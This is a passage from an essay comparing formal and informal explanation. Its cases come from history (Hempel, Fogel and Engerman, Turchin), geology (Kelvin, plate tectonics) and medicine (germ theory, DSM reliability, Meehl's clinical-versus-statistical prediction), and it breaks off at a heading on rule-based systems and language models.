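Penn and Számadó's verdict depends partly on what one calls the handicap principle, since Grafen could be said to have picked the better of Zahavi's ideas and made it exact. In Carnap's terms, his explication was exact and fruitful, but it was not similar enough to Zahavi's 1975 claim for its success to support that claim. Biologists nevertheless went on describing honest signals as wasteful for decades. Penn and Számadó blame this partly on eminent supporters and partly on a bad inference. Because Grafen's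 model, like handicap models, used costs to explain honesty, people assumed that it was a handicap model.

The early models gave good reason to doubt Zahavi's verbal argument of 1975. If Penn and Számadó are right, the later mistake was mainly in how Grafen explained his equations in words, and many of the biologists who accepted his conclusion could not easily check it because the mathematics was, as one critic put it, "brilliant but arcane".

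## Explaining the human past and the Earth's past

Historians and geologists mostly study things that happened once. Nobody can rerun the French Revolution or the cooling of the Earth with one condition changed, so they rely on the evidence that survives. People have tried to explain some of these events both in words and in equations, so the results of the two approaches can be compared.

### Hempel's laws and two replies

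The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) that historians explain events the same way physicists do. His example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The radiator was full of water, its cap was tight, and the temperature fell below freezing. Water expands when it freezes, and metal breaks under enough pressure. The crack follows from the conditions that night together with these two general laws. Hempel thought every real explanation had this form.

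Historians rarely write this way. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) recounts that Hempel thought they often offered only an "explanation sketch" that further research would have to fill in. He also thought that they left out some laws because everyone knows them. Karl Popper, who held a similar view, gave the example of the first partition of Poland in 1772. A historian who says that Poland could not resist Russia, Prussia and Austria together assumes that a hugely outnumbered army never beats one that is about equally well armed and led. If historians stated all such laws exactly, they would have formalized history.

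Laws that could explain historical events are hard to find. People often act out of self-interest and satisfied populations seldom revolt, but generalizations like these have too many exceptions for anyone to deduce a particular war or revolution from them. A historian can remove the exceptions by adding conditions, but after enough additions the law covers only the case it was supposed to explain.

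The philosopher William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), argued that historians often don't need such laws. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV stopped threatening Holland with his army, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained that Louis was annoyed with the English king, James II, and expected an invasion to start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe. Louis was wrong about the civil war, but the explanation shows that easing the pressure on Holland made sense given what he believed and wanted. Another king in the same position could have kept up the pressure without refuting Trevelyan's explanation of Louis, so the explanation doesn't depend on a law about what kings always do.

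Hempel replied that a good reason for doing something does not explain why somebody did it, because people often fail to do what they have good reason to do. The explanation must add that Louis was rational and that rational people in his position would probably act as he did, which is a general law. This seems right, but the law adds very little to the explanation because it applies equally to Louis and William. The two men differed in what they believed and wanted, which historians learn from letters and dispatches. A newly found letter could show that Trevelyan was mistaken.

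Louis Mink gave a different reply in the 1960s. He objected to philosophers who regarded history as a science that had not yet matured. He argued that historians have a skill of their own, synoptic judgment, which is the ability to grasp many events together and see how each contributes to the whole. Someone who reads only the last page of a history of the Reformation learns very little, whereas a chemist can use Richter's figure for magnesia without knowing how Richter got it.

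According to *Collingwood and Weber vs. Mink* (2011), Mink held that facts become historical facts only as parts of narratives, and that people cannot compare narratives with the facts or with one another. James writes that from about 1970 Mink argued that historical narratives are imaginative constructions and do not represent the past. These claims go too far. If a dispatch warning Louis of William's preparations turned up in Louis's papers, a narrative in which he knew nothing of them would be worse than one in which he knew. If historians couldn't make such comparisons, it is hard to see how their results could accumulate, and history would have a poor claim to maturity.

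### Measuring slavery

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman tried to settle a historical dispute by measurement in *Time on the Cross* (1974). Many historians had argued that slavery in the American South was unprofitable and would soon have died out without the Civil War. Fogel and Engerman used census returns, plantation records and records of slave sales to calculate what slaveholders earned and how efficiently their farms ran. They measured efficiency by dividing a farm's output by a weighted combination of the labor, land and capital it used. By this measure, southern farms in 1860 were about 35 percent more efficient than northern ones. Fogel and Engerman attributed much of the difference to large plantations, where slaves worked in closely supervised gangs.

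Critics objected to how Fogel and Engerman interpreted the numbers. Farms grew different crops, so they had to add up output by its value. If the price of cotton rises by a fifth, a cotton farm looks a fifth more efficient even though it has produced no more cotton. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued that the 1860 census reflected an exceptionally good year for cotton. Other critics asked whether producing more by forcing people to work harder should count as efficiency.

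The book's treatment of punishment shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Fogel and Engerman used a Louisiana planter's diary to calculate that he whipped his slaves an average of 0.7 times per worker per year. The historian Herbert Gutman pointed out that, by the same records, someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days. The average makes whipping seem fairly rare, but Gutman's figure is a better guide to how it frightened the people who had to watch.

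Fogel and Engerman's economic conclusions have withstood criticism better than their account of how slaveholders treated slaves. Economic historians now generally accept that slavery was profitable and was not about to collapse on its own, although they still argue about how efficient it was. Calculation was well suited to the question of profit because slaveholders ran businesses and kept accounts.

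### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Peter Turchin, who began as an ecologist, has tried to apply mathematics to much more of history. He calls his approach cliodynamics, and in UConn Today's *Social Instability Lies Ahead, Researcher Says* he describes it as treating history as "just another science". In 2010 he forecast that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade.

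Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the model behind this forecast. It develops a theory by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict what will set one off, but pressure builds up slowly enough to measure. The model calculates political stress by multiplying three quantities:

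stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Discontent rises when wages fall relative to the size of the economy and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. The state is weak when its debt is large and few people trust it. Because the equation multiplies these quantities, it gives a country with no national debt a political stress of zero, however poor and angry its people are. This odd result is much easier to notice in an equation than in prose.

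Let w be the typical wage divided by GDP per person, and e the share of the population who belong to the elite. Elite numbers change according to

de/dt = μ(w₀ − w)/w

where μ and w₀ are constants. When w is below w₀, employers keep more of what workers produce, and people move up into the elite. If λ is the share of the population who work, average elite income, again relative to GDP per person, is

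ε = (1 − λw)/e

Suppose half the population works, the elite are 1 percent, and w, the average wage divided by GDP per person, is 1. The elite then share half of GDP, so their average income is 50 times GDP per person. If w falls to 0.8, they share 60 percent of GDP, and their average income rises to 60 times GDP per person. If their numbers then double, it drops to 30 times. In Turchin's theory, this is when members of the elite turn on one another and look for support among discontented workers.

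Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of demonstrations and riots up to 2018. In the United States both had been rare for decades before 2010, and afterward they increased about tenfold. So the forecast did not just extend the existing trend, and many people in 2010 would have thought it wrong. But "growing instability" is vague, and the forecasters themselves chose how to measure it ten years after making the forecast. Unrest also increased in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had yet built a full version of the model. Perhaps the theory applies there too, or perhaps something else, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, increased unrest in all four countries.

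In *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) tested the theory's reasoning on American data. Turchin had blamed falling relative wages largely on a surplus of workers. Georgescu cites estimates that labor supply accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in wage changes between 1980 and 2016, compared with 63 percent for automation. The equations imply that elite incomes should rise and then fall as relative wages decline, but she found that elite incomes kept rising. She accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies. If she is right about the United States, the forecast came true for reasons other than those Turchin gave.

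Georgescu could test the prediction about elite incomes because Turchin had written it as an equation. But *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts 35 works mainly about this theory, and only two were meant to test it. One is Georgescu's, and the other is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast.

### Moralizing gods and missing records

Turchin also helped create Seshat, a databank on past societies. Researchers have used it to test the theory that belief in gods who punish people for wronging each other made large societies possible by helping strangers cooperate. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) gathered data on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years and combined 51 measures of social complexity into one score. In the twelve regions with scores from both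 before and after the first evidence of moralizing gods, complexity grew more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as it did afterward. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that such gods usually appeared after societies had become large, typically once they had about a million people.

In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that the databank listed 490 of its 801 observations of belief in moralizing gods as unknown. The analysis had treated all 490 as absences. Only one of the twelve regions had a recorded absence before the first recorded presence, and historians disputed that case.

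This matters because evidence of belief usually requires writing. Suppose a people started to worship a moralizing god in 1000 BC but wrote nothing about it until 500 BC. The databank would date the god to 500 BC, and five centuries of growth in social complexity would seem to precede it. For Hawaii, the recorded date was the arrival of Europeans who could write the beliefs down. Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this problem and replied that in nine of the twelve regions writing was older than the first evidence of such gods, by 400 years on average. But people can write about things like taxes and grain for centuries before they record what their gods care about. When Beheim and colleagues moved each god's first appearance back by just one century, the result reversed, and complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before.

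Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 and then published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), which they say confirms the original finding. In a later paper, *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues reported that warfare and productive agriculture were major causes of both complex societies and moralizing religion. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Beheim's co-authors include leading supporters of the theory and six people who work on another database of religious history.

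Because Whitehouse and colleagues had published their code, critics could find the exact line that turned "unknown" into "absent". A historian who made the same assumption in a narrative might never have stated it. But critics could not learn from the code what to infer when the sources don't mention something, which historians have always had to judge for themselves. *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020) raises serious concerns about how the Seshat team coded historical evidence. In *A new era in the study of global history is born*, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood or misrepresented the team's methods.

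### Whether narrative explanation is final

Most historical explanation is still informal, no matter how many history articles contain numbers. Historians who disagree about why Louis XIV eased the pressure on Holland go back to the documents and argue. Narrative explanation goes back at least to the fifth century BC, when Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War by the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Historians still argue about wars in much the same terms.

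Narrative is a way of explaining things, not a single theory, and historians often replace particular narratives. For example, they dropped the story that slavery was a dying business after calculations contradicted it. Narratives about profits, prices or populations may often last only until somebody collects enough data to test them.

Formal explanations are less likely to replace narratives of particular decisions. An equation that replaced Trevelyan's account of Louis would have to include Louis's beliefs and aims. Historians can learn those only by reading and interpreting the documents, and that work already supplies most of the explanation. Revolutions are harder to judge because they involve both decisions and slow, measurable changes. Turchin's theory has not replaced narratives about them, but it is new and few people have tested it, so it is too early to conclude that no such theory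 will.

### Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age

In the early nineteenth century most geologists put no limit on the Earth's age. Kelvin, who thought that knowledge without numbers was hardly science, set out to calculate a limit. Rock gets hotter with depth, so the Earth must be losing heat. If it started out hot, the rate of heat loss should indicate how long it has been cooling.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth had solidified at one temperature throughout and that heat then moved through it only by conduction. The cooling starts at the surface and works its way inward, and cooling a layer twice as thick takes four times as long. After a time t, the temperature near the surface rises with depth at the rate

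G = T/√(πkt)

where T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, and k measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Solving for time gives

t = T²/(πkG²)

Kelvin took the Earth's initial temperature, T, to be about 3,900 K, based on experiments on melting rock. He took G, the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface, to be 0.0365 K per meter, a middling value from measurements in several parts of the world. With a thermal diffusivity, k, of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s, the Earth's age, t, is about 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 96 million years. Because the age is inversely proportional to the square of G, doubling G reduces the age to 24 million years, and halving it raises the age to about 384 million. Kelvin gave a range of 24 to 400 million years and later settled on about 20 million.

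The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) points out that Kelvin's method still gives 24 to 96 million years with modern values, so better measurements would not have fixed his estimate. According to his formula, an Earth as old as ours would get only about 5 degrees hotter per kilometer of depth, instead of the 36 or so that he used. He also calculated that the Sun could have shone for no more than 100 million years, assuming that its energy came from contraction under gravity. This was wrong too, since the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but the agreement between two seemingly independent results probably made him more confident in both.

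John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the mistake. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Perry wrote that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he examined the assumptions instead. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth's interior was rigid and that heat moved no more easily there than near the surface. Perry suggested that the interior might flow over long periods, even if it was solid by ordinary standards. Hot material would then rise and keep the underside of the crust hot.

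A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a solid lid of thickness L covers an interior that stirs itself so well that it has the same temperature T throughout. Heat escapes through the surface of a sphere of radius R but comes from its whole volume, so

dT/dt = −3kT/(RL)

If the lid is 50 kilometers thick, the temperature in it at first rises by 3,900/50, or 78 degrees, per kilometer of depth. With Earth's radius R at 6,371 kilometers, this gradient takes about 2.1 billion years to fall to Kelvin's 36.5 degrees per kilometer. Perry's own calculation allowed ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years.

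In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that new measurements gave no reason to think that rock conducts heat better when it is hotter. This answered one of Perry's suggestions but did not address the possibility that the Earth's interior flows. England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, show that Kelvin did not go wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, though many people still think so. In a rigid Earth, only heat from about the outermost 100 kilometers could reach the surface in 100 million years, so adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation barely changes the answer.

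In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned against being beguiled by "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises". He questioned whether the Earth had ever been molten, and suggested that atoms might contain enormous stores of energy that could keep the Sun shining. He also criticized his own profession, accusing geologists of making "reckless drafts on the bank of time".

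Geologists had inferred a very old Earth from thick layers of sediment and deep valleys, which seemed to have formed as slowly as similar features form today. This reasoning did not depend on knowledge of the Earth's interior, so Kelvin's mistaken premise could not affect it. It showed that a great deal of time had passed, but not how much. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he was happy to allow ten billion years, which is more than twice the Earth's actual age. According to American Scientist, geologists' own estimates were often worse than Kelvin's, and they learned from the dispute that the Earth's age was finite and worth calculating.

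The figure of 4.5 billion years also came from mathematics. Half of any quantity of uranium-238 decays, eventually into lead, in about 4.5 billion years. A mineral that began with no lead and now has one lead atom from this decay for each remaining uranium-238 atom is therefore about that old. The geologists' informal argument correctly showed that Kelvin's calculation allowed too little time, but it could not have replaced a calculation with sound premises.

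### Drifting continents

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His evidence was mostly informal. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same kinds of rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Wegener suggested that tidal forces and a weak push toward the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation, had moved the continents.

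The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to push continents through the rock of the ocean floor. A tidal force strong enough to do it would have stopped the Earth from rotating within about a year. The calculation was correct and a good objection to Wegener's mechanism. But Jeffreys concluded that the continents could not have moved at all, which did not follow, because something else might have moved them. Much like Kelvin, he thought the Earth's interior was too strong to flow. An article in American Scientist suggests that geologists might have accepted drift decades earlier if they had understood Perry's argument. This is possible, though the historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that many American geologists rejected drift for reasons that had little to do with its mechanism.

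New evidence from the ocean floor changed most geologists' minds in the 1960s. Molten rock rises along ridges in the middle of the oceans, hardens, and moves away on both sides. As it hardens, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so matching magnetic stripes form on either side of a ridge. Continents travel with the ocean floor as parts of large rigid plates, rather than plowing through it.

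Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan then made the theory precise with a theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century. Any movement of a rigid piece of a sphere's surface amounts to a rotation about some line through the sphere's center. If one plate rotates relative to another at a rate ω, the speed at a point on their boundary is

v = ωR sin θ

where R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between that point and the place where the line comes out of the surface. At one degree every three million years, the plates separate by about 3.7 centimeters a year where θ is 90 degrees, and by half as much where it is 30 degrees. Morgan found that the Atlantic was widening at rates that varied in this way.

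Rotations can also be combined. If we know how Africa moves relative to South America, and how South America moves relative to a third plate, we can calculate how Africa moves relative to the third. In 1968 Xavier Le Pichon divided the Earth's surface into six plates, for which five rotations determine the relative motion of all fifteen pairs. He used spreading rates at the ridges to calculate how fast plates were converging in places where nobody had measured it. Richter's tables had likewise let chemists calculate quantities they had not measured. Comparing fossils could not have produced these speeds, and satellite measurements have since confirmed that rates calculated this way are close to the real ones.

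The rotations describe how plates move but not what moves them. Jeffreys had used mathematics to analyze forces inside the Earth, which nobody understood well. Morgan and Le Pichon calculated only with motions, for which they had good evidence. They also had the idea of a rigid plate, which came from observations of earthquakes and the sea floor. Without that idea, Euler's theorem would have been of little use to geologists.

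### What famous cases can show

Kelvin's case shows that a correct calculation can be less reliable than an informal argument about the same question. Plate tectonics shows that mathematics can greatly improve a theory that was first stated in words. These two cases don't show how often either happens.

Famous cases are a poor sample for estimating how reliable calculations about the Earth's past are. People retell the story of Kelvin because an eminent physicist was wrong and less prestigious geologists were right. When a calculation corrects a geologist's guess, hardly anybody writes about it fifty years later. Kelvin and Jeffreys also made much the same mistake about whether rock can flow, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Perry used equations too, so he and Kelvin differed in their premises, not in how formal their arguments were.

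The weakness of Kelvin's premise looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. He had evidence from the tides that the Earth is about as rigid as steel, and it does behave that way over a few hours, but not over millions of years. To find out whether formal arguments usually do better than informal ones, someone would have to list disputes of this kind without knowing who had won, and then count how often each kind of argument was right.

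## Formal rules and informal theory in medicine

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared doctors with formulas by giving both the same cases and counting which gets more of them right. This is a fair test of informal against formal judgment, and the results are better evidence than stories about Kelvin. But people use "formal" for different things in medicine. Germ theory explains what causes disease, the checklists in a psychiatric manual sort patients into categories, and a formula for predicting who will recover is a rule for making decisions. Medicine can have any one of these without the others, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others.

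Booß-Bavnbek calls medicine mature in its thinking but says that its results do not last. From the fifth century BC, Greek physicians looked for natural causes of illness instead of spirits, much as doctors do now, but hardly anybody still believes their theory of the body's four fluids. Mature thinking meets only half of the definition of a mature science used here, which also requires results to accumulate. Germ theory has a better claim to meeting that requirement.

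### Germ theory and its exceptions

Germ theory holds that particular microbes cause particular diseases. In 1890 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch published conditions, now known as Koch's postulates, for showing that a microbe causes a disease. Investigators must find the microbe in every patient with the disease and in no healthy person. They must grow it outside the body in a pure culture, and the culture must produce the disease in a healthy animal.

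*How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* explains that Koch treated germs as both necessary and sufficient for disease. This is nearly a formula, in which a person has cholera if and only if he has the cholera bacterium. But it was wrong. Koch himself found healthy carriers of the bacterium, and he dropped the requirement that it be absent from everyone without the disease.

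Others noticed the exceptions too. *New Developments in the Germ Theory of Disease*, an 1897 article, compares the theory to astronomy, in which circular orbits gave way to ellipses and then to more complicated curves. It reports that bacteriologists had reluctantly concluded that a germ causes disease only when it is virulent. Koch responded differently, describing in 1902 people who carry typhoid bacteria without symptoms and can infect others. The best-known carrier was Mary Mallon, a New York cook who never felt ill but spread typhoid to many people, several of whom died. According to *Typhoid and the Military in the Early 20th Century*, bacteriologists shifted from searching for microbes to searching for the people who carried them.

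Others could check Koch's claim about healthy carriers of typhoid by growing the bacteria from the carriers' stools. Health officials also learned from the revised theory that they should test the healthy cook when a household falls ill. These are reasons to accept the revision, even though a theory that survives by adding exceptions can look suspicious. Supporters of ego depletion also had an explanation for the result that went against them.

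*Importance of Molecular Data to Identify Fungal Plant Pathogens* lists other cases in which Koch's postulates failed: microbes that nobody can grow in culture, diseases with several causes, and diseases such as diphtheria, in which the bacteria multiply in one place and their toxin does damage in another. In each case doctors kept germ theory but relaxed the postulates, which were its most exact part.

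Researchers discovered that a single bacterium causes a wasting disease of the lungs, swollen glands in the neck and a deformed spine, and that drugs that kill it can cure all three. These findings are empirical, even though doctors now say that someone has tuberculosis only if he has this bacterium, which makes it true by definition that every case involves it.

Specialists also use germ theory informally when they disagree. In the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Other doctors changed their minds mainly because of biopsies and trials in which antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back. They needed statistics to interpret the trials, but nobody derived the answer from a mathematical theory of infection. After more than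 a century, germ theory is about as good a candidate for a final informal theory as cell theory.

Epidemic models build on germ theory rather than replacing it. They assume that infection passes from person to person, and researchers use them to answer questions about populations that germ theory leaves open. Rubella, for example, is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may have a child with serious birth defects. Vaccinating some children protects them, but it also makes the virus rarer, so the others catch it later in life, when they may be pregnant. This reasoning is easy to follow in words, but it is much harder to tell whether vaccinating only some children does more good than harm.

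Suppose that people live for L years on average and that a share v of them are vaccinated at birth. In a simple version of the epidemic model with births and deaths, people who are still susceptible catch the disease at a yearly rate of

λ = (R0(1 − v) − 1)/L

The share of people who catch it between the ages of 20 and 40, if everyone lives that long, is then

(1 − v)(e^(−20λ) − e^(−40λ))

If R0 is 10 and L is 70, about 7 percent of people catch rubella at those ages when nobody is vaccinated. Vaccinating half of all babies raises this to about 11 percent, vaccinating roughly 70 percent leaves it unchanged, and vaccinating 80 percent lowers it to about 4 percent.

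Booß-Bavnbek reports that models of this kind predicted the danger of voluntary rubella vaccination and that Greece suffered for ignoring the warning. Greek doctors had vaccinated fewer than half of children for years, and after an epidemic in 1993, 25 babies were born with confirmed rubella damage. Booß-Bavnbek considers any coverage below the critical level dangerous. That seems too broad, because in this example the critical level is 90 percent and the harm ends at a much lower level of coverage. Still, nobody could have found either level without a model.

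### Checklists for mental disorders

Psychiatry has no equivalent of germ theory to explain what causes mental disorders. Psychiatrists can't identify most disorders with a blood test, and for a long time they often disagreed about which disorder a patient had. The first two editions of the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, described each disorder in a short paragraph, and clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled the description. *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* says that clinicians found this easy but did it inconsistently. Around 1970, researchers found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who tended to diagnose mood disorders.

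In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *Science* that psychiatric hospitals had admitted healthy people who pretended to hear voices. Later research has cast serious doubt on his report, but it embarrassed the profession at the time. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* names it as one of psychiatry's wake-up calls.

Robert Spitzer led the third edition, DSM-III, which appeared in 1980 and replaced the paragraphs with checklists. Its writers left out hypothetical causes. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that they wanted a common vocabulary first and hoped that evidence for the categories would come later.

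The current checklist for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Patients can meet this rule with 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. The rule states exactly how many symptoms are required, but it contains no theory of why they occur together.

Spitzer and other researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa. If p is the share of patients on whom two clinicians agree, and c is the share on whom they would agree by chance, then

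kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses schizophrenia in 20 of them. They both diagnose it in 10 patients and both rule it out in 70, so they agree 80 percent of the time. If each had picked 20 patients at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 patients, 4 with the diagnosis and 64 without it. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 when clinicians always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

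The checklists seemed at first to make diagnoses more reliable. In the DSM-III field trials, kappa was 0.81 for schizophrenia, compared with 0.57 in earlier studies that Spitzer had reviewed. But in the DSM-5 trials, published in 2013, kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that the standard also changed. In the 1970s Spitzer called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 researchers described 0.40 to 0.59 as good.

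Some of the decline may come from how researchers ran the trials. In the DSM-5 trials two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and patients do not always tell both the same thing. Boberg and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose diagnoses from the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which also uses explicit criteria. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55 percent of the time. They would have agreed 13.1 percent of the time by chance, so a statistic much like kappa comes to (0.55 − 0.131)/(1 − 0.131), or 0.48. Doctors with more experience did not agree significantly more often. Printing explicit criteria in a manual has clearly not been enough to make doctors agree reliably, though the criteria may still be useful, since many of the doctors may not have consulted them.

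Higher agreement would not make the diagnoses valid. Two doctors who sorted patients by month of birth would have a kappa of 1 but learn nothing about anyone's illness. To show that a category is valid, psychiatrists need other evidence, such as signs that the disorder runs in families, follows a typical course or responds to a particular treatment. Boberg and colleagues compared the doctors' answers with diagnoses that specialists had agreed on beforehand. The answers matched 94 percent of the time for the bipolar case but only 37 to 54 percent of the time for the three schizophrenia cases. The specialists' diagnoses were also psychiatrists' opinions, so the comparison doesn't test whether schizophrenia is a single illness.

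Tyrer (2018), in *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder had entered DSM-III only on the chairman's casting vote. Spitzer, who was in the audience, growled, "Don't you believe in democracy?" Tyrer's subtitle describes agreement as "halfway to truth", which slightly overstates the case. Agreement is necessary for reliable diagnosis, since doctors who disagree about a patient can't all be right, but nobody knows how close it brings them to the truth.

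### Doctors against formulas

Decision formulas have done much better than the checklists, although they often contain even less theory. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgments with simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe several studies that compare informal and formal prediction. In a 1941 study, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The researcher Wittman made hers by adding up ratings on 30 items. Her scale was right about 81 percent of the time overall, and the psychiatrists about 45 percent. The staff who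 judged the outcomes had probably made some of the predictions too, which should have helped the psychiatrists.

William Grove and his colleagues later collected 136 studies in which experts and a mechanical procedure had predicted the same outcomes, such as diagnoses, college grades, parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove and Meehl counted a win only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, the mechanical procedure won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the two tied in 64. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of the mechanical procedures at about 10 percent and found that they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. A tie still favors the mechanical procedure, because it is usually cheaper than consulting experts.

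In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies in which experts did better than the formula.

One of clinicians' many objections to these results is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining a person forced to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one bullet and the other five. The player is unique and will play only once, but would be foolish not to care which revolver they get.

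A more interesting objection comes from an example of Meehl's. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday, and then we learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. We should ignore the formula. Clinicians say they often know facts like this about their patients.

Grove and Meehl answer that if clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would do better than it overall, since the two are right equally often when they agree. In the studies, clinicians don't do better. But as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, this does not show that clinicians should never overrule the formula. In 30 disagreements about a yes-or-no question, for example, the formula might be right 18 times and the clinician 12. Perhaps 5 of these cases involve something like a broken leg, and the clinician is right in 4 of them. In the other 25 he has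 merely weighed the ordinary facts badly, and he is right in only 8. The best policy would be to follow the formula except in those 5 cases. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could recognize such cases.

Some clinicians reply that their aim is to understand patients, not to predict what they will do. Grove and Meehl call this argument immoral because the patient or the taxpayer is paying for a good decision. Their objection is fair when the task is to decide whom to release or treat, but not when a scientist wants to know what schizophrenia is, because a formula can predict an illness well without explaining it.

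Some items on Wittman's scale came from psychoanalysis, including a rating of whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Few psychiatrists would now accept the theory behind that rating, but the scale could work even if the theory was false, as long as enough of its items correlated with recovery.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the weights in a formula often hardly matter. He used students' test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how professors would later rate them as graduate students. Adding up the three measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's own judgments had a correlation of only 0.19, although Dawes could use just 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. Without a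 theory of marriage, he also predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love.

Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a researcher's formula that combined the recorded features did. The formula relied on the doctors' knowledge of what to look for under the microscope, which no formula could have supplied.

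Grove's figures therefore don't show that medicine needs a formal theory. Grove and Meehl say that predicting people's behavior from a causal theory requires a fairly complete theory and accurate measurements of everything in it, which no social science has. A statistical formula predicts better than people do partly because it needs neither. It applies the same weights every time, while people change theirs from case to case.

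The formulas' advantage also looks smaller in ordinary medicine than in Grove's whole collection. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found that rules and clinicians missed about the same proportion of diagnoses in 36 of 46 comparisons. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of predictions about how patients would fare. They measured how often a patient who went on to have the outcome in question had received a higher risk estimate than one who did not. The median was 73 percent for the models and 71 percent for the clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, the models did better in 31, and the clinicians did better in 35.

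The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration. Predictions are well calibrated when, for example, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk have the outcome. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so none of these figures is very secure. But they are a good reason not to quote Meehl as if formulas beat doctors at everything. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks gray and is struggling to breathe, and the formula may have no item for that.

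### From written rules to language models

The electroshock scale and Dawes's formulas were each used to answer a single question. In the 1970s computer scientists came much closer to formalizing medicine when they tried to turn specialists' knowledge into explicit rules.

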